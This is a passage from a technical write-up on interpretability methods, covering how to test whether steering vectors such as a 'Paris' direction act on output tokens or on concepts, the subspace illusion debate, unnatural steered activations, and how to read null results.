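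The lens has directions only for single tokens in the vocabulary. This doesn't affect the running example, because "Paris" is usually one token. But "blackmail" shows up as "black", and "European capital" has no direction of its own, so the lens can't check the vector for that rival concept.

In roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, the lens gave mostly noise. In the last few layers, it showed the predicted next word and agreed with the logit lens. In the layers between, its directions did more than promote words. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered "8", and swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer to "6". Although these directions are defined by the words they lead the model to output, later layers used them as concepts. High output alignment therefore doesn't show that a vector acts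 only on the output word.

### Tests that separate the routes

Several tests can separate the routes for the Paris vector:

| Test | If the vector only points at the word | If later layers process it as the city |
|---|---|---|
| Add the vector after the last layer | Most of the effect remains | Much of the effect disappears |
| Remove the component that favours "Paris" over "Tokyo" | The effect disappears | Some of the effect may remain |
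| Measure related words, and the city's name in Chinese | They rise only by their direct contributions | They rise by more |
| Ask for a fact about the city | The answer stays the same | The answer fits Paris |

For the second test, the researcher projects $g$ out of the steering vector, which makes the direct contribution exactly zero for this pair of words. If steering still raises "Paris" relative to "Tokyo", the later layers must be responsible (apart from the small normalisation term). If the effect disappears, the result is ambiguous, because later layers may use the removed component. The Anthropic researchers found something similar when they split concept vectors into a part made of a few Jacobian-lens directions and a remainder. The first part held only 6% to 7% of the variance, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with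 5% when they swapped the remainder.

A vector that represents the city of Paris should also favour synonyms, translations and related words such as "France" or "Seine". But these words probably have rows in the unembedding matrix similar to the row for "Paris", so a vector that acts directly on "Paris" would raise them a little too. The researcher should calculate the vector's direct contribution to each word and check whether the word rises by more than that.

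Testing in another language has the same weakness. The Anthropic researchers asked Claude in Chinese for the opposite of "small", and swapped the English directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer". The answer changed from the Chinese word for "big" to the Chinese word for "long". In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, a researcher who had repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B cautioned that a word and its translation may have similar token directions. If so, swapping the English directions could directly change the probabilities of the Chinese words.

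The strongest test uses a question whose answer depends on the concept but is a different word. Two examples are the swap from spider to ant and the swap from Spanish to French that made the model name Victor Hugo. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, swapping that step gave the matching new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

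The reviewer considered how the direct route could produce even this result. For "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", the row for "Paris" might be close to the row for "France" plus a general direction for capital cities. Inserting "France" would then insert some of "Paris" as well. Anthropic's evidence against this is that swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer. If the intermediate swaps had worked by inserting some of the answer, both kinds should have taken effect at the same depth. In the Qwen model, however, the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts, so the objection may hold there.

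A good prompt for Paris has an answer unrelated to the word "Paris", such as "The international dialling code for the city my sister has just moved to is +". The code is 33 for Paris and 81 for Tokyo, so in a model that encodes digits separately, the target is "3" and the control is "8". The researcher first checks that the model answers correctly when the prompt names each city, then calculates the vector's direct contribution to "3" minus its direct contribution to "8", which should be close to zero. Adding the vector only at the word "city" removes the direct contribution. It also gives the model more opportunity to look up the code, if the layer is early enough. A vector added at layer 22 of 26 might represent Paris well but be added too late to change the number.

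## What the score shows about the model's use of a concept

The dialling-code question can show that later layers use the Paris vector as information about the city, but not that the model relies on the same direction when a prompt mentions the Eiffel Tower.

### Three claims and their tests

A researcher could be making any of three claims about a direction, and each needs a different experiment:

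| Claim | Experiment | Supporting result for the Paris vector |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the direction can produce the output (sufficiency) | Add it where the concept is absent | "Paris" rises after "My sister has just moved to" |
| The model needs the direction (necessity) | Set its coordinate to the average where the concept is present | "Paris" falls after "The Eiffel Tower is in" |
| The model normally computes with the direction | Change the coordinate only by natural amounts, and trace which parts of the network write and read it | The coordinate from the Eiffel Tower prompt raises "Paris" over "Rome" in the Colosseum prompt, through parts that the model normally uses |

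Adding a steering vector can show that the vector changes the probability of "Paris", but not that the model uses that direction in ordinary runs, because the researcher supplies the vector. In those runs, the model's activations might never shift that far in that direction, or the model might predict "Paris" using other parts of the network.

Neither of the first two claims implies the other. If a model holds two copies of a fact, adding either copy may produce the answer, while removing one changes little. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) found the reverse in vision-language models, for attention heads instead of directions. Disabling at most 27 heads, 2.3% of the total, removed at least 90% of the effect on questions about directional relations between objects. But performance stayed at zero until the researchers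 had restored nearly all the heads, so a small set of heads could not do the task alone.

The third claim is the hardest to establish. Suppose, as before, that the coordinate averages 10 in texts about Paris and 8 in ordinary texts. A push of 2 is then a natural size because it matches that difference, while a push of 50 far exceeds it. If a push of natural size closes much of the gap between two real prompts, the differences that occur in ordinary text probably matter to the output. Even then, the push may act through a route that the model doesn't normally use, so the researcher also has to find out which components write to and read from the direction in unsteered runs.

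### Adding and removing the language axis

Srivastav added and projected out the same direction. Qwen 3.5-2B wrote 89% Chinese characters in response to Chinese prompts, and steering towards English nearly eliminated them across a broad range of layers. Projecting the direction out at a single early or middle layer left the share of Chinese characters close to 89%, but doing so at the last layer reduced it to 17.6%.

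Adding the direction and removing it both change the language at the last layer. In the middle layers, the model responds when the direction is added but does not seem to depend on it. Srivastav concludes that the direction is a useful part of a broader representation of language, possibly spread over many directions. Later layers may also restore the missing component, since the prompt is still in Chinese. Projecting the direction out at every later layer as well would test this.

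The drop at the last layer is also hard to interpret. Srivastav reads it as a fallback to English, not as proof that the direction is strictly necessary, and other results in the study fit that reading. In all eight comparisons involving English, steering towards English succeeded more often than steering away from it. In the Qwen 3.5-9B sweep, steering towards English succeeded in 82.5% of outputs and steering away from it in 6.6%. Some of the larger Qwen models also drifted towards English when Srivastav pushed them in random directions. If many kinds of disturbance make a model switch to English, a switch after removal is weak evidence about this particular direction. Random edits of the same size at the last layer would provide a baseline.

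English prompts would make the removal test even weaker, because a model that defaults to English would continue in English whether or not its output depended on the direction.

### Truth directions that read well and steer badly

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* compared domain-general and domain-specific truth directions. To find the domain-general directions, the researchers trained a probe on all their types of true and false statements together, projected out its direction, and repeated the process. They then found the domain-specific directions by training probes on single domains using what was left.

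The paper tests steering in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,024 factual questions. It pairs each correct answer with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. It then measures how much steering changes the difference between their log-probabilities (correct minus wrong), and calls this change $\Delta$diff.

A positive $\Delta$diff means that steering made the correct answer more likely relative to the wrong one, regardless of the sign of the steering strength. The researchers used a strength of −2, which subtracts each direction, presumably because their probes treated lying as the positive class, as the paper does when it describes its sycophancy data.

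The mean $\Delta$diff was +0.05 for the domain-specific directions and −0.07 for the domain-general one. Both effects are small, multiplying the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong answer's by 1.05 and 0.93, respectively.

The effects grew with the model's initial confidence in the correct answer. They were minimal in the lowest tenth of questions, where the model had given the wrong answer a higher probability. In the highest tenth, they were about +0.10 for the specific directions and −0.11 for the general one. Steering therefore strengthened or weakened the model's existing preferences and did little to correct its mistakes. The helpful directions worked mainly by making the wrong answer less likely. This hardly matters in practice when the model is already confident, since a fall of 0.10 in log-probability takes an answer from 0.1% to 0.09%. The general direction made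 both answers more likely, especially the wrong one.

The paper describes most of the domain-specific directions as "causally utilized by the model". The addition experiments don't support this claim, because they show only that the model responds slightly when these directions are added.

The general direction may have failed for several reasons. The researchers suggest that it mixes factual truth with sycophancy, which the factual questions don't test. The sycophancy direction did even more harm than the general one. They also suggest that the general direction is a sum of domain-specific directions, and that only those affect the output. But the specific directions in this experiment can't add up to it, because the researchers found them after projecting out the general ones, which makes them perpendicular to it. The general direction may also have the wrong sign for steering, like the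 inverted directions described earlier. Repeating the test at +2 would check this.

### The subspace illusion

An intervention can use values from real runs, change the output as predicted, and still act through a pathway that is normally inactive. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) called this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

Suppose a component's activation has two numbers. The first is 2 on prompts about Paris and 0 on prompts about Rome, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 on every prompt, but raising it would cause later layers to make "Paris" more likely. The model's answer comes from another component, so neither number contributes to it.

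A researcher now tests the direction $u = (1,1)/\sqrt2$. The coordinate along it is $\sqrt2$ for the Paris prompt, at $(2,0)$, and 0 for the Rome prompt, at $(0,0)$. Giving the Rome prompt the Paris coordinate produces

$$(0,0) + \sqrt2\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2} = (1,1)$$

The second number is now 1, which never happens in an ordinary run, and "Paris" becomes more likely. The direction looks like the model's representation of Paris because it combines a number that differs between the prompts with a number that can change the output. Copying only the first number, or the whole activation, gives $(2,0)$, which has no effect because no later layer uses the first number. Copying only the second number leaves the activation at $(0,0)$. When copying along a direction changes the output but copying the whole activation doesn't, the direction may not be the model's representation of the concept.

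Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 small, using sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". They used gradient descent to train a direction to carry the order of the two names, then replaced the coordinate along that direction with the one from the same sentence with the names reversed. They measured what percentage of the logit difference between the right and wrong names this swap removed. If it removes more than 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.

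| Location | Trained direction | Direction without its unread part | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the feed-forward network of layer 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

The feed-forward network has 3,072 internal numbers, which a matrix compresses to 768 before they reach the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions therefore have no effect on anything later, and these make up the unread part in the first row. Makelov and colleagues found no dimensions in the residual stream that were unread by all later heads, so they removed the part unread by three heads known to copy the name. The three scores in the residual stream row are similar, as one would expect if the model really uses the direction. But in the feed-forward network, they could find a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the network's weights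 with random ones.

Steering vectors are usually added to the residual stream, where the unread part is less of a problem. But adding a vector can raise the target token's probability even without an unread part. In the invented example, adding $(0,1)$ alone would make "Paris" more likely, and gradient descent could easily find that vector. The difference of means would not produce it, because the second number is the same on every prompt.

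### What survives the reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defended the training method, which several of them had developed. They argued that these are facts about how networks represent information and that "illusion" is the wrong word for them. They also argued that removing the unread part is a bad test, because a faithful direction can have an unread part too.

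Their example, taken from the original paper, is a toy network that turns an input $x$ into $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second number plus the third. The third number carries the signal, so the direction $(0,0,1)$ should pass the test. They calculated that this direction keeps only 20% of its effect when the part that doesn't affect the output is removed.

That figure depends on leaving the remaining part, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, at its reduced length. If it is rescaled to length one, as the formula for replacing a coordinate requires, it has 100% of the effect. But the remaining part of the illusory direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ points the same way, so after rescaling, the illusory direction passes the test too. The test therefore can't separate good directions from bad ones in this network, which supports the reply's doubts about the test but not the reply's calculation. Makelov and colleagues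 had themselves called the distinction artificial in the toy network.

The other objections concern the evidence from real models. In GPT-2, the feed-forward direction switched the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the residual-stream direction. Wu and colleagues regard 4.2% as a failure to find anything. In the original paper, Makelov and colleagues argue that one component seldom decides an answer alone, and that three components with this effect would together change it. In a second experiment, they trained directions to make GPT-2 XL swap facts, such as placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues rightly object that such a direction may not work for any other pair.

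The basic argument still holds because nobody disputes the algebra, and the reply's own measurements in GPT-2 gave similar accuracies (4% and 70%). The strongest remaining evidence is the contrast between 46.7% for one direction and −8% for the whole activation, which doesn't depend on splitting the direction into parts. The feed-forward network may contain two real signals that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues allow for this, but think it implausible in every layer where such directions seem to exist. Either way, the direction can influence the output even though the component as a whole normally contributes nothing to it.

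The same work gives an example of good evidence that a model normally uses a direction. The residual-stream direction separated the two name orders in unsteered runs, and earlier heads known to steer the model away from the repeated name wrote to it. It also had a cosine of 0.78 with a separately calculated direction, the one that most strongly shifts the attention of the name-copying heads. Equivalent evidence for the Paris vector would identify the components that write its direction after "Eiffel Tower" and those that read it before the model answers.

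### Activations that no text produces

In the invented example, the intervention worked by giving a number a value that it never has in ordinary text. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that steering nearly always does something similar. With a random vector or a difference of means, there is almost surely no prompt that would produce the steered activations. Because prompts are discrete and activations are continuous, this would be true of even a tiny push. The mismatch matters only if it makes later layers behave differently.

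*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes harmless divergences from pernicious ones. If later layers use only the sign of a coordinate, an unusually large value with the right sign is harmless. An intervention is pernicious if it activates part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs.

They show that adding a difference of means can change a network's output through a unit that natural inputs never activate. In their small network, three units feed a score, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural activations. Those of class A activate either the first or the second unit, and those of class B activate none, so the third unit is always silent. Adding the difference of means makes the network classify both class B activations as class A. One gets a positive score through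 the first unit, as class A inputs do, but the other gets it only through the third, and this difference can't be seen from the outputs alone.

They suggest a safeguard: moving the steered activation to the nearest weighted average of natural class A activations. In the example, this removes the effect in both cases, including the one that used a normal unit, because the nearest point is the exact average of the two class A activations, which the network doesn't assign to class A either. An effect that disappears under this safeguard is therefore suspect, but not necessarily artificial.

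Checking each dimension separately can miss unnatural activations, as the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions showed. For the Paris vector, the researcher can instead measure the distance from each steered activation to its nearest neighbours among activations from real texts about Paris, then compare this with the usual distances between those real activations. Grant and colleagues made a similar comparison between whole distributions and found that three common kinds of intervention, including mean differences, moved activations further than natural variation would. The researcher can check more directly by listing the neurons in later layers that become active only in steered runs.

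An unnatural activation can also have effects that the test prompts don't reveal. In an extension of the small network, the same push gave the intended answer in some contexts and an unrelated third answer in others. In separate simulations, Grant and colleagues trained directions on some classes and tested them on others. Directions that produced less natural activations transferred less well, and the degree of divergence from natural activations explained 73% of the variation in accuracy. These were small networks with artificial data, so the figure may not carry over to language models.

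### Interpreting a null result

If the Paris vector has no clear effect, the researcher should first check how large an effect the data could have missed. With a natural gap of 4.3 in logit difference and a 95% interval from −0.5 to +0.6, the vector closes at most about 14% of the gap. With an interval from −4 to +4, the experiment has shown almost nothing. If the interval is narrow, there are several possible explanations:

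| Explanation | Observation that points to it |
|---|---|
| Wrong layer or position | The same vector, at the same relative strength, works elsewhere |
| Too little strength | The effect appears at a higher strength, before the output degrades |
| Nonlinear code | Copying whole activations from Paris prompts works, but no single vector works across prompts |
| Compensation by later layers | The change fades over the next few layers, and an effect appears when the researcher holds the coordinate fixed in all of them |
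| The model doesn't use the concept here | Changing the concept in the text doesn't change the output either |

Experiments have to vary layer and strength together. *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for steering a model's output language, found that vectors from probes worked at strengths of 1 and 2.5 only in the very early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Beyond layer 10, they needed higher strengths, so a test at layer 15 and strength 1 would have wrongly suggested that they were useless. Braun suggests that the necessary strength may also vary between prompts. If so, a single strength could be too weak for some prompts and destructive for others. Plotting a separate dose-response curve for each prompt would show this variation.

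Averaging can miss a concept entirely if the model encodes it nonlinearly. If a model arranges the days of the week in a circle, the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday. The seven steps form a closed loop, so they add up to zero, and a contrastive-pair mean for "one day later" would be zero even if the model used the circle perfectly. Long differences within pairs that cancel in the average are a sign of this. In their audit of 17 models, Wu, Zhao and Chen had a related problem with neurons that respond to numbers. When they ranked neurons by linear correlation with the number, they found only those whose activity rises or falls steadily. When they used a criterion that allowed for curves, they found that every model had hundreds to thousands of neurons that respond most to some number in the middle of the range.

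Compensation by other parts of the model is a particular risk when removing a direction. In the GPT-2 name task, some heads act as backups for the heads that normally copy the name, so removing a component can have little effect even when the model normally uses it. Later layers may also counteract an added vector, in which case the vector's direct contribution to the logit difference is positive and the later layers' contribution is negative.

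The last explanation is the hardest to establish. If replacing "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum" changes the answer, the model is using some information about the landmark. A null result is then evidence only against the tested direction, as with the Spanish direction. A null result for a single neuron is even weaker evidence. When Wu, Zhao and Chen clamped the neurons that responded most selectively to a concept, the output got worse and the concept did not appear, but a direction spread across many neurons did steer the model.
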